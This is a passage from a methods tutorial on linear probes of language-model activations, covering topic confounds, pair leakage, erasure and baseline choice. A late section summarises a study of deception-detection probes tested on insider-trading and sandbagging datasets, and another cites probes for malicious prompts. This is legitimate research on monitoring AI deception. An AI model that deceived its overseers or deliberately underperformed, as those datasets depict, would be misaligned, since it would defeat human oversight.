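Choosing the layer on the test topics instead would inflate the result, just as testing many layers produces false positives. If the random error in each layer's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 32 equally good layers would score up to about 4 points too high on average, depending on how similar the layers are.

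The inner loop in step 2 also has to hold out topics, because a random split inside the training data can favour the wrong layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives an extreme example. Probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But on negated versions of the statements, they had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, labelling true statements false and false ones true. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds. Testing only on other simple statements would have given no reason to prefer the middle layers to layer 4.

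Fixing the layer in advance takes less computation. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) usually chose the layer using part of the training data. When he held out whole continents, he used a fixed layer 60% of the way through the model, because the data he would have used to choose one included places on every continent.

Scaling with the mean of all prompts would let the test topic influence the training data. Subtracting the test topic's own mean causes a larger distortion because it removes the topic's baseline αₜ. As in Merin's experiment with digits, a test done this way can show that the condition is represented, but not that a probe could detect it in a single new prompt.

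Once every topic has been tested, the scores can be pooled to compute one AUROC, or an AUROC can be computed within each topic and the results averaged. Pooling compares urgent messages about baking with routine ones about medicine, so differences between topic baselines count as errors. In the previous section's eight-topic example, urgent messages had the higher average on seven topics. But across all 64 pairings of an urgent average with a routine one, the urgent average is higher in only 38, which gives an AUROC of 0.59. The pooled AUROC is the relevant one for an alarm with a single threshold for all topics, while the within-topic average shows how well the probe detects the condition itself.

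Error bars should again treat topics as the sample. Even then they are approximate, because the eight probes are not independent. Each trains on seven topics, and any two probes share six of them.

### How pair leakage works

Pair leakage occurs when a split by prompt puts one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. If a random split assigns 80% of the prompts to training, about 80% of the test prompts have a partner in the training set. The partner is a near copy with the opposite label.

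Write the two activations in a pair as s + d for the urgent prompt and s − d for the routine one. Here s is what the two prompts share, and d is half the difference between them. Suppose that the urgent prompt is in the training set. The probe has to give it a positive score:

score of the urgent prompt = w · s + w · d

where w is the vector of weights that the probe learns. Because s contains details of this pair that few other training prompts have, such as a crown that fell out, the probe can satisfy the requirement mostly through w · s. The partner in the test set then gets:

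score of the routine prompt = w · s − w · d

If w · s is larger than w · d, this score is also positive and the probe labels the routine prompt urgent. The more the probe has memorised its training pairs, the more often it gives a test prompt its partner's label, which is always wrong. Its test accuracy can therefore fall well below 50%.

The same leak has the opposite effect on a probe trained on differences. Researchers often turn each pair into two training examples, Δ (urgent minus routine) with one label and −Δ (routine minus urgent) with the other. If Δ is in the training set and −Δ is in the test set, then

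w · (−Δ) = −(w · Δ)

so the probe labels −Δ correctly whenever it has fitted Δ. For every pair that crosses the split, the test accuracy is just the training accuracy, and a probe with enough dimensions can bring that close to 100% on pure noise.

The researcher can check for this error by counting the pairs that have one member on each side of the split. The count has to be zero.

### Kirin's corrected results

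Both effects occurred in one project. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tested whether a language model's activations reveal which of two replies a person preferred. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The data came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people chose between two final replies to the same conversation. Here the conversation corresponds to the topic, and the condition is whether a reply was preferred or rejected.

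The first version of the paper reported that a linear probe trained on differences picked the preferred reply 84.5% of the time. A second linear probe, which labelled single replies as preferred or rejected, was right only 21.75% of the time. Kirin took this 63-point gap as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, rather than as a property of each one.

Both numbers came from splitting the data by row instead of by pair. The test set for the first probe contained exact negatives of its training examples. For the second probe, 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. If that probe guessed on the other 26%, it must have given about 88% of the replies with a partner in the training set their partner's label.

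The third version, from November 2026, uses 32,000 pairs for training and 8,000 others for testing. The probe on differences now scores 61.5%, or 60.6% when it reads the activations from all four passes instead of only the last. The probe on single replies labels 54.9% correctly. When Kirin ranked the two replies in each pair by that probe's scores, the ranking picked the preferred reply 60.8% of the time. That is 0.7 points below the probe on differences, a gap that can't be distinguished from zero. Ranking is easier than labelling because comparing two scores cancels most of the baseline that the replies share.

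The claim about comparisons had a second weakness, which no split could have fixed. A linear probe scores a difference as w · (preferred − rejected), which equals w · preferred minus w · rejected. This is the same as scoring each reply separately and then subtracting, so a linear probe's results cannot distinguish the two theories. Kirin now treats the question as open.

The paper also corrects two errors that have nothing to do with the split:

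| Measurement | Before | After | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on differences, version 1 | 84.5% | 61.5% | pair leakage |
| Linear probe on single replies, version 1 | 21.75% | 54.9% | pair leakage |
| Small neural network comparing two replies, version 1 | 95.2% | 64.7% | the preferred reply always came first in the test |
| Linear probe on differences, version 2 | 56.5% | 60.6% | the software cut off the ends of long conversations |

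The neural network had learned to favour whichever reply came first. Putting the preferred reply second reduced its accuracy to 19.2%, and averaging over both orders gave the corrected figure. Cutting off the ends of the conversations made version 2's result too low, because the two conversations in a pair differ only in the final reply. In 8.1% of the test pairs, the shortened texts were identical, and the analysis counted all these ties as errors.

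A probe that had learned nothing would score about 50% in a balanced two-way test, so an accuracy far below that is a warning sign. The result of 21.75% might have prompted a search for mistakes if the row of 84.5% had not been there, but version 1 used the low score as its main evidence.

### A second case, from fact-checking

In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) found the same error in an earlier version of his analysis. Some fact-checking systems have a language model split a text into single claims and then check each one. Yen gave a model biographies with one altered year. When the instructions allowed corrections, the model sometimes wrote the year it had learned in training instead of the year in the text.

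Yen trained a probe on NQ-Swap, a dataset in which each question comes with two versions of a passage. One version contains the usual answer, and the other replaces it with a wrong name of the same kind, which contradicts what the model has learned. The probe had to use 852 activations to tell the two versions apart. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its accuracy was 0.244 when the data was split by row and 0.56, only slightly better than guessing, when both versions of a question were kept on the same side of the train-test split. The best layer reached about 0.88.

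Yen had also used the leaky split to choose which layer to study, layer 20. The probe at that layer barely separated 108 claims containing the remembered year from 62 containing the altered one, with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.98 at layer 28. Removing the leak didn't solve this problem. Accuracy on new NQ-Swap questions was still higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at layer 28 (0.82), so performance on one kind of conflict was a poor guide to the best layer for the other.

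Even the 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks. Yen projected the same 170 claims onto random directions, and at layer 28 the middle 95% of these directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. This may be because the two groups of claims differ along a few high-variance directions, so almost any direction picks up some of the difference, but Yen did not test this. After correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat the random directions only at layer 28, and only under two of the three methods for drawing them. A probe that has learned nothing relevant can therefore get a high AUROC on a small test set, even if the training and test data share no pairs.

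### How much accuracy drops on new topics

Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, made the first broad comparison of probes on familiar and new topics. They used 25,492 arguments about eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy, and trained probes on eight language models for four tasks. The tasks were to identify the grammatical relation between two words, a word's part of speech, the type of a named entity (such as a person or organisation), and the stance of an argument (for, against or neutral). They trained probes for each task once with all topics in both the training and test data, and once with different topics in each.

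They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of assigned labels that are correct, averaged over labels and scaled from 0 to 100. On new topics, the average score fell by 0.5 points for parts of speech and 1.2 for grammatical relations, but by 4.5 for named entities and 11.0 for stance. The drop is largest where the label depends on meaning. Nouns are used in much the same way in any debate, but arguments for gun control share little vocabulary with arguments for nuclear energy.

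New words account for part of the drop. Named entities that did not appear in training scored 5 to 6 points below the average for all entities, and such entities were more common when the topics were new.

The best model on familiar topics was not always the best on new ones. BART, a model from 2019, led the eight models on stance with 60.8 on familiar topics but came third on new ones with 44.4. Larger models also lost more. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 66.8 to 44.2, slightly below the 45.9 of ALBERT, which has about a thousandth as many parameters. Random guessing among three labels would score roughly 33, so Llama 2 lost about two thirds of its lead over guessing. Removing duplicate texts from the training data seemed to help. The average drop over the four tasks was 8.8 points for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and 6.2 for the version trained without duplicates. Waldis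 and colleagues do not claim that any of these differences is causal, since the models differ in many ways at once.

Later studies found similar drops in current models. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with a random split and 0.997 on the datasets' official test sets, which came from the same sources as the training prompts. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912, so the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4% with the random split to 8.8%. Across four models, the difference between tests on the training sources and tests on held-out datasets ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

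Many of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can predict the label by recognising the dataset. This explains only part of the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture. The datasets differ in more than topic, as do the essay collections of Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of topic alone.

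A probe can fail on new topics even when a general direction exists. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes for truth across definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Most worked well outside the domain they were trained on, but they failed on some kinds of lying, including sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the domains together performed well on these lies too. When training covers one domain, many directions separate true from false, and the data provides no basis for choosing the one that works elsewhere. Leave-one-topic-out testing reduces this problem by training on every topic except one, but only if the topics are varied enough to include something similar to the cases where single-domain probes fail.

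### What shared vocabulary can achieve on new topics

Holding out topics does not stop a probe from learning topic cues. As Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan point out about their essays, it only penalises a probe for using them. It does not penalise the use of cues common to all topics. Noël used word counts to separate test-like from everyday prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, even though he kept all versions of each prompt body on the same side of the split. The same procedure gave about 0.515 with randomly shuffled labels, so a fault in the split did not cause the result.

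Barenholtz measured how well vocabulary alone could reproduce several published findings by replacing each model's activations with averages of static word vectors, such as GloVe's, and rerunning the original analyses. These averages ignore word order and context.

One of the findings Barenholtz examined was Anthropic's emotion vectors. He used 709 stories from an independent replication, covering 12 emotions and 100 topics. Like Anthropic's stories, these were not allowed to name the emotion. He computed directions from the stories on 75 topics and tested them on 188 stories about the other 25. The averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the rest with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the set of word vectors. Using them to choose among the 12 emotions gave the right answer for 41 to 51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

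No topic occurred in both training and test data, so the success can't come from the words of a particular topic. But stories about grief resemble each other whether the plot concerns a fence or a delayed flight, and banning the word "grief" leaves all the words that usually accompany it. Barenholtz also built directions from the static vectors of the 12 emotion words, without any stories, and these had a mean AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80.

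He checked this on Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.82 for all comments and about 0.01 lower after he removed every comment with an emotion word or a synonym. A rule against naming the condition therefore protects much less than it seems to.

These results mean that accuracy on held-out topics isn't enough to show that a model represents a concept as well as the words associated with it. They don't show that the emotion vectors in Claude represent only vocabulary, because Barenholtz had no activations from Claude for these stories, and a model can represent both. A better test also scores a text-only baseline on the same split. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) does this with a separate text-embedding model, and its probe beats that baseline by a wider margin on held-out topics than on familiar ones.

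### The within-group score

Barenholtz's analysis of geography addresses a related problem. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a Llama 2 model's activations on the place names. They measured success by R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than predicting the average for every place, and a negative value means they are worse than that.

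Latitude and longitude vary mostly between countries. A probe that recognises only the country can therefore have a high R² without placing anything correctly inside it. To separate the two abilities, Barenholtz subtracted each country's mean from the true coordinates and from the predictions, and then correlated what was left. A small invented example shows the calculation for latitude:

| Country | True latitude | Prediction | True minus country mean | Prediction minus country mean |
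|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 46 | 47 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 44 | 45 | −2 | −1 |
| B | 12 | 9 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 10 | −2 | 0 |

The predictions have an R² of 0.99 because they put every place in roughly the right part of the world. The last two columns have a correlation of exactly 0, so the predictions contain no information about how far north or south a place is within its country.

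In the terms of the score equation, the country is the topic and its mean is the baseline. R² gives credit for predicting the baseline, and the within-group correlation removes it. On 6,690 places that the probes had not seen, the results were:

| What the prediction uses | R² for latitude and longitude | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.47 and 0.53 | 0.06 and 0.05 |
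| Activations of Pythia 2.8B | 0.76 and 0.79 | 0.20 and 0.12 |
| Activations of Llama 2 7B | 0.88 and 0.88 | 0.35 and 0.23 |
| The mean coordinates of the true country | 0.96 and 0.97 | 0 |

Knowing only the country would give better predictions than the Llama 2 probe. When Barenholtz replaced each of the probe's predictions with its average prediction for the true country, R² rose to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the differences the probe predicted within countries lowered its overall accuracy.

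The low within-country correlations partly result from how the probe was trained. Only about 4% of the variation in latitude lies within countries, so fitting it does little to reduce the total error that the probe is trained to minimise. Barenholtz subtracted from the Llama 2 activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, and a new probe on the remainder reached within-country correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The activations therefore contain more information about local geography than the first probe used. A researcher who wants to know whether a condition is represented within topics should train the probe on within-topic differences as well as test it on them.

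Barenholtz grants that the language models did better than averaged word vectors. The Llama 2 probe was much more accurate overall, and even its small advantage within countries was statistically reliable. Part of the difference is because averaged word vectors don't distinguish between places that share a name. He therefore also tested vectors built for individual Wikipedia articles, each of which represents a specific place. These matched Pythia with an R² of 0.79, but Llama 2 was still more precise. For places that had an article vector, half of Llama 2's predictions fell within 758 kilometres of the true location, compared with 2,448 kilometres for the article vectors.

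Language models also outperformed averaged word vectors in a study of pain. The word vectors separated descriptions of pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. The word vectors were much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which all 25 models could do. Word vectors also don't produce answers, so they can't reproduce experiments in which changing a model's activations changes its answers. Barenholtz concludes only that accurate decoding is insufficient evidence that language models have internal models of the world, not that they lack them.

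His test places come from countries that are also in the training data, so the scores above correspond to a split by pair rather than by topic. When he held out each of five continents in turn, every representation did worse than predicting the average, with an R² of −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama 2. This test is harsh because a linear probe trained without the Americas has to predict longitudes far outside the range of its training data. He also held out whole periods when predicting the year of death of historical figures. Llama 2 had an R² of 0.19 and GloVe −0.11, so the probe on the language model's activations generalized somewhat to new periods, unlike the probe on word vectors.

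For emotions, Barenholtz considers the steering experiments and a set of graded scenarios the strongest published evidence. In these scenarios, the wording stays almost constant while one quantity changes, so averaged word vectors provide almost no basis for telling the levels apart.

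## Removing topic from activations by calculation

Researchers can only pair prompts that they write or select themselves. In chat logs or someone else's dataset, most of the urgent prompts may come from one topic and most of the routine ones from another. Researchers can still estimate what topic contributes to the activations and subtract it, but if the estimate includes part of the effect they are studying, the subtraction removes that part too.

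### Subtracting each topic's mean

The simplest correction is topic-mean centring:

centred activation = activation − mean activation of all prompts on the same topic

Suppose that half the prompts on every topic are urgent. Along any direction, the topic mean then contains μ, the topic baseline αₜ and half the effect of urgency, (δ + γₜ)/2. Subtracting this mean leaves +(δ + γₜ)/2 in the urgent prompts and −(δ + γₜ)/2 in the routine ones, plus noise. The two groups therefore differ by δ + γₜ, as in the paired analysis.

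With unequal shares, centring removes part of the effect. In this example, urgency adds exactly 1 to the score on both topics, and there is no noise:

| Topic | Urgent prompts | Routine prompts | Topic mean | Urgent, centred | Routine, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8, each scoring 7 | 2, each scoring 6 | 6.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Baking | 2, each scoring 3 | 8, each scoring 2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

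The raw means are 6.2 for urgent prompts and 2.8 for routine ones, a difference of 3.4. Centring overcorrects this difference because eight of the ten medical prompts are urgent. The medical mean therefore includes 0.8 of the urgency effect, and subtracting it leaves the urgent medical prompts with only 0.2. After centring, the means are 0.32 for urgent prompts and −0.32 for routine ones, so the estimated effect is 0.64, while the true effect is 1.

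If the effect is the same on every topic, centring keeps a fraction of it equal to the within-topic share of the variance in x. Here x has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 within each topic and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 overall, so centring keeps 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64 of the effect.

A regression on topic and condition together repairs the error:

score = constant for the topic + b × x

This is equivalent to centring the score and x within each topic and then fitting a line through the origin. In medicine, x averages 0.8, so its centred value is 0.2 for urgent prompts and −0.8 for routine ones. These equal the centred scores in the table, as do the values for baking, so the slope b is 1. Running the regression on every component of the activation gives a corrected direction.

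The adjustment works only if some topics contain both urgent and routine prompts. A topic with only urgent prompts adds no information about b, since x doesn't vary within it. If every topic is like that, no calculation can separate the effect of urgency from that of topic. The regression weights each topic by its number of prompts times the share of urgent ones times the share of routine ones. A topic with 10 urgent and 10 routine prompts gets a weight of 5, and one with 19 and 1 gets 0.95. If the effect varies by topic, the estimate mainly reflects the topics with a balanced mix of prompts.

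For a single new prompt, the mean activation for its topic is usually unknown. The researcher therefore uses the regression to compute the direction, then projects raw activations onto it, so the scores of new prompts again include their topic baselines.

### Erasing topic labels

Linear erasure avoids the need to know a new prompt's topic. *LEACE* (2023) derives a formula that prevents every linear classifier from recovering a chosen label, while changing the activations as little as possible. The formula produces one fixed map for all prompts:

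new activation = A × activation + b

The matrix A and the vector b are calculated from prompts with known topics. On those prompts, the map they define gives every topic the same mean activation. With ten topics, the map has to remove at most nine directions.

Unlike centring, erasure can remove part of the effect even when the conditions are balanced. Centring shifts the activations of all prompts on a topic by the same amount, so the difference between any two of them stays the same. Erasure deletes directions, along with any part of the effect that lies in them. Suppose that the average medical and baking activations differ along (1, 0), and that urgency moves every activation by (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the first coordinate makes the two averages equal but reduces the urgency effect to (0, 0.8), which is a fifth shorter. LEACE chooses the angle of its projection from the data, so the loss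 will differ from this example. A researcher with a few within-topic pairs can measure the loss by comparing the difference inside each pair before and after erasure.

If the conditions are also unbalanced across topics, the difference between topic means contains some of the condition's effect. In the example with medicine and baking, the difference includes 0.6 of the effect of urgency, because 80% of the prompts are urgent in one topic and 20% in the other. Erasing this difference therefore removes some of the effect of urgency too.

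The best evidence on how well erasure works comes from document embeddings, and it concerns language and source rather than topic. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, tested several methods on six collections, one of which contains Swiss legal texts in German, French and Italian. Before erasure, a linear classifier identified the language almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). Because texts in the same language had similar embeddings, a text's translation was among its ten nearest neighbours only 49% of the time. After LEACE with the true language labels, the AUROC fell to 0.577 on held-out documents, and the translation was among the ten nearest neighbours 97% of the time.

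A small neural network could still identify the language after erasure, with an AUROC of 0.923. A linear probe or a projection can't use the information that remains, but a language model's later layers are nonlinear, so erasing a topic linearly at one layer doesn't prove that the rest of the model can't use it.

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), an earlier study of erasure in embeddings, found that LEACE helped most when the language or source lay along the direction of greatest variance. A contrast between two languages easily produces such a direction. Fifty topics would probably spread over many directions, making it more likely that some overlap with the effect being studied.

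### Clusters in place of labels

Some datasets have no topic labels, so researchers look for groups in the activations themselves. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, developed such a method for probes that also train without labels for the condition. One of these probes, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), reads each statement with two opposite endings, such as "positive" and "negative" after a film review. It assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises:

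(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second pushes them away from 0.5. A probe can satisfy this formula by using any prominent feature that differs between the two versions. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues appended one random word to half of the prompts and another to the rest, and found that CCS probes often learned to distinguish the two words.

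Both versions of a review end in the same random word, yet its effect doesn't cancel when the probe compares them. Laurito and colleagues explain this by assuming that the model represents some combinations of features along their own directions. A direction for "the answer is positive and the last word is shed" takes different values in the two versions, and the difference depends on the random word. This is an interaction, like γₜ in the score equation, so subtracting one version from the other doesn't remove it.

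Cluster-Norm averages the two activations in each pair, groups these averages with a clustering algorithm, and then rescales the activations inside each cluster:

normalised activation = (activation − mean in its cluster) / standard deviation in its cluster

The calculation treats the two endings separately, so each cluster has one mean for "positive" and one for "negative". The standard method uses the same formula with all the data as a single cluster. Laurito and colleagues compared them on Mistral-7B with CCS and with CRC-TPC, a simpler method that classifies pairs by the direction in which their differences vary most. The table shows accuracy, with guessing at 0.50:

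| Experiment | Method | One cluster | Cluster-Norm | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word appended | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random word appended | CRC-TPC | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Prompt states someone's opinion of the film | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Prompt states someone's opinion of the film | CRC-TPC | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| True and false claims, nothing added | CCS | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
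| True and false claims, nothing added | CRC-TPC | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The method helped most when the experimenters had planted an obvious distraction, and made almost no difference without one. In the last experiment, accuracy with CRC-TPC rose to 0.79, with or without clustering, when the prompt told the model to interpret claims literally and avoid common myths. The probes were evidently sensitive to something that activation clusters didn't capture.

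Cluster-Norm assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about which ending is true. If a cluster contained only positive reviews, "positive" would be the true ending in every pair. Subtracting the mean for each ending would then remove the difference between true and false, just as centring removes the effect from a topic with only one condition. The assumption is questionable for film reviews, because both versions contain the whole review and the model probably represents its tone. The gains in the table suggest that the clusters didn't follow tone closely in these experiments, but they could with another dataset or model.

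Kiepura and colleagues later clustered document embeddings and used the cluster numbers as labels for LEACE. On the Swiss texts, the clusters matched the three languages so well that the result was the same as with the true labels. On summaries of US Supreme Court cases from two sources, the result depended on the embedding model. They tested two models, and the algorithm chose two clusters for each. For one model, the clusters closely followed the sources, and the AUROC after erasure was within about 0.05 of the AUROC with the true labels. For the other, the clusters had almost no relation to the sources, and the gap was 0.34. Finding the right number of clusters therefore doesn't show that the clusters match the true groups. A researcher can check this by labelling a sample of prompts by hand and comparing the labels with the clusters.

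### Projecting out neutral text

Several studies of emotion in 2026 used a correction that needs neither topic labels nor clusters. They ran the model on emotionally neutral text and found the principal components of its activations, which are the directions of greatest variance, in descending order. They kept enough components to account for half of the variance and removed them from each emotion vector:

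cleaned vector = vector − sum over components of (vector · component) × component

Each component is a unit vector. The method assumes that whatever varies most in neutral text is irrelevant to emotion, and it needs neutral text that covers the topics of the prompts. Hollowell generated 500 neutral dialogues on the same 100 topics as his emotion stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used 40 neutral stories, which can cover only a small range of topics.

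In Hollowell's study, the projection removed 18% of the raw variance of the emotion vectors. Chance can't explain this much overlap with neutral text. Gemma's activations have 4,608 dimensions, and 500 dialogues define at most 499 components, so removing all of them would remove only about 11% of the variance of random vectors. The removed part could be contamination in the emotion vectors, or emotional meaning that also varies a little in neutral dialogue.

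Comparing results with and without the projection helps distinguish the two. Cleaning raised the correlation between Hollowell's vectors and human ratings from 0.68 to 0.72 for pleasantness and from 0.62 to 0.67 for arousal. When he applied the same procedure to the model's input vectors for single tokens, before any layer had processed them, the correlation again rose for pleasantness, from 0.38 to 0.48, but fell for arousal, from 0.28 to 0.18.

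*Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal disputes, reports that its cleaned directions ranked the correct emotion 3.9th out of 23 on average, compared with 12th by chance. This comparison is with chance, so it doesn't show how much the cleaning contributed.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) directly compares results with and without cleaning in two small Qwen models. Averaged over layers, the AUROC for telling eight emotions apart rose from about 0.61 to 0.89 after cleaning. At the layers chosen for later experiments, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text. If an emotion vector tilts even slightly towards that component, irrelevant variation swamps its scores, which would explain the large gain.

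The same projection didn't improve probes for positive and negative sentiment. Khan and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the eight emotion scores, and accuracy was 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points lower with cleaned vectors in all four comparisons. Training can already produce weights that cancel variation common to all eight scores, so there was less for cleaning to improve. The small losses are consistent with their warning that the projection may discard relevant information.

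This version of the method does very little to control for topic. If one component holds 99% of the variance, a threshold of 50% removes only that component, and any topic differences along the other directions stay in the vectors. Khan and colleagues note that every threshold from 30% to 70% would have had the same result at those layers. Before relying on this correction, a researcher should check how many components it removes and whether a probe can still identify the topic afterwards.

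Removing more components can also remove meaning. Kiepura and colleagues removed the leading components of the Swiss texts' embeddings without using labels. With two components removed, searches for a translation succeeded 97% of the time, about as often as with supervised erasure. Removing 22 or 23 components reduced this to 88%, while the AUROC for identifying the language fell only from 0.634 to 0.600, so the later removals deleted mostly meaning.

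### How the baseline changes the answer

*The Pain Axis* (2026) illustrates how much a conclusion can depend on what the researcher subtracts. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg asked whether language models represent pain separately from fear and other negative states. Their main set has 100 sentences about pain and 100 controls, 20 each on fear, negative emotion, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. The pain direction is the mean activation on the pain sentences minus the mean on all the controls. They then projected out the leading components of the control activations, as in the emotion studies, except that these controls include fear.

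They computed the fear direction against neutral sentences only. Its cosine with the pain direction was +0.12, which suggests that the two have little in common. They then recomputed all directions against a common baseline:

| Baseline | Pain and fear | Pain and negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled controls for pain, neutral sentences for the other direction | +0.12 | +0.21 |
| Neutral sentences for both | +0.58 | +0.77 |
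| Pooled controls for both | +0.08 | +0.14 |

The first row averages 25 models and the other two average 23 of them, because the activations of the remaining two contained invalid values.

Simple arithmetic produces a similar change. Suppose that pain, fear, negative emotion and bad events each combine a shared "unpleasant" part with a part of their own, while bodily sensations have only a part of their own. All these parts have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Measured from neutral sentences, pain and fear share one of their two parts, so their cosine is 0.5. The mean of the five control categories contains 0.6 of the unpleasant part and 0.2 of fear's own part. Subtracting this mean from pain leaves 0.4 of the unpleasant part and −0.2 of fear's own part. The dot product with fear is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives a cosine of 0.12. This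 calculation leaves out the projection step, so the close match with the measured value is partly luck.

The meaning of the cosine between pain and fear depends on the baseline. With neutral sentences as the baseline, it measures how similarly pain and fear differ from an ordinary state, and the two are fairly similar. With pooled controls as the baseline, the pain direction represents what distinguishes pain from the controls, so a low cosine with fear is largely a consequence of the design. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that pain shares a substantial component with fear but also has a distinct remainder that is consistent across models.

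The result for sadness supports this reading. Its cosine with the pain direction was +0.38, the highest of any negative state the researchers tested. They attribute this to sadness's similarity to psychological suffering. But sadness was also the only one of those states that was not among the five control categories, so the pooled baseline didn't subtract it.

The baseline also determines whether topic stays in a direction, as with the unpaired queries of Řeháček and colleagues. Researchers who report a cosine between two directions should therefore state the baseline used for each and, ideally, recompute the cosine using the same baseline for both.

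### Selecting components that transfer

A researcher can keep the directions that work across datasets instead of removing those that seem to carry topic. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). They took the 100 leading principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the role-play data and looked for a subset that would transfer.

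The first search added one component at a time, always the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. It needed only 8 to 15 components. Since it uses labels from the dataset it is trying to predict, it gives an upper limit on what selection could achieve rather than a usable method. For a second search without such labels, a language model read the role-play examples at both extremes of each component, described the contrast between them, and rated how well it would generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components with the top rating in two separate runs. The table shows the AUROC on the two datasets where the original probe did poorly:

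| What the probe could use | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| The full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labelled test data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap on the first dataset and 25% on the second. The third dataset was uninformative because the original probe already reached 0.874.

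Yoo and Skapars also trained a probe on the 81 components that the language model had rejected. This probe did worse on all three datasets than the one trained on the 19 selected components, so the selection had kept the more useful part of the signal. Choosing the components with the greatest variance did much worse than the labelled search on both difficult datasets. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the original probe did not help either, because most of them failed to transfer.

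The method assumes that topic and condition fall into different components. Principal components depend only on variance, so a single component can mix the two, and the researcher then has to keep or discard both. All the results come from one model, one layer and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether changing the selected components changes the model's behaviour.

### Fitting corrections on training topics only

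All these corrections use quantities estimated from data, such as topic means, cluster boundaries, principal components or the matrix A. Like the scaling in the leave-one-topic-out procedure, these quantities must be estimated from the training topics alone.

Centring can leak information because the centred activations within a topic always add up to zero, so each can be calculated from the others. When a topic has just one pair, the two centred activations are negatives of each other, so splitting the pair between training and test data causes the same leak as Δ and −Δ did in Kirin's first version. The regression adds a second leak because it needs the condition of every prompt, including the labels that the probe has to predict.

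If the researcher fits the erasure map on all topics, it also removes the baselines of the test topics, whereas a new topic in actual use would keep its baseline. Even on new documents from familiar languages and sources, supervised erasure in Kiepura and colleagues' experiments left an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.66 for five of the six collections tested with their main embedding model and 0.58 for the sixth, where chance is 0.5. Erasing a topic that was absent from training is harder still, because a map fitted on ten topics removes at most nine directions, and most of an eleventh topic's baseline may lie outside them.

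Barenholtz followed the stricter procedure in his tests with static word vectors. In every cross-validated analysis, he used only the training data to recompute the directions, the scaling and the components to remove. For the emotion stories, he also divided the neutral dialogues by topic and computed the components only from dialogues on training topics. Using all the dialogues would have let the correction adapt to the test topics, even with no test stories in the training set.

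## When the effect differs from topic to topic

Pairing, centring and erasure are meant to remove the topic baseline αₜ, not γₜ, the amount by which the condition's effect on topic t differs from the average effect. Statisticians call this variation topic-by-condition interaction. Subtracting a routine prompt from its urgent partner cancels whatever the two share, but γₜ remains because it occurs only in the urgent one.

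Suppose that urgency raises the score by 1 on medical prompts and lowers it by 1 on baking prompts. Three researchers each write perfectly matched pairs but choose a different mix of topics:

| Share of pairs that are medical | Average effect of urgency |
|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | +0.6 |

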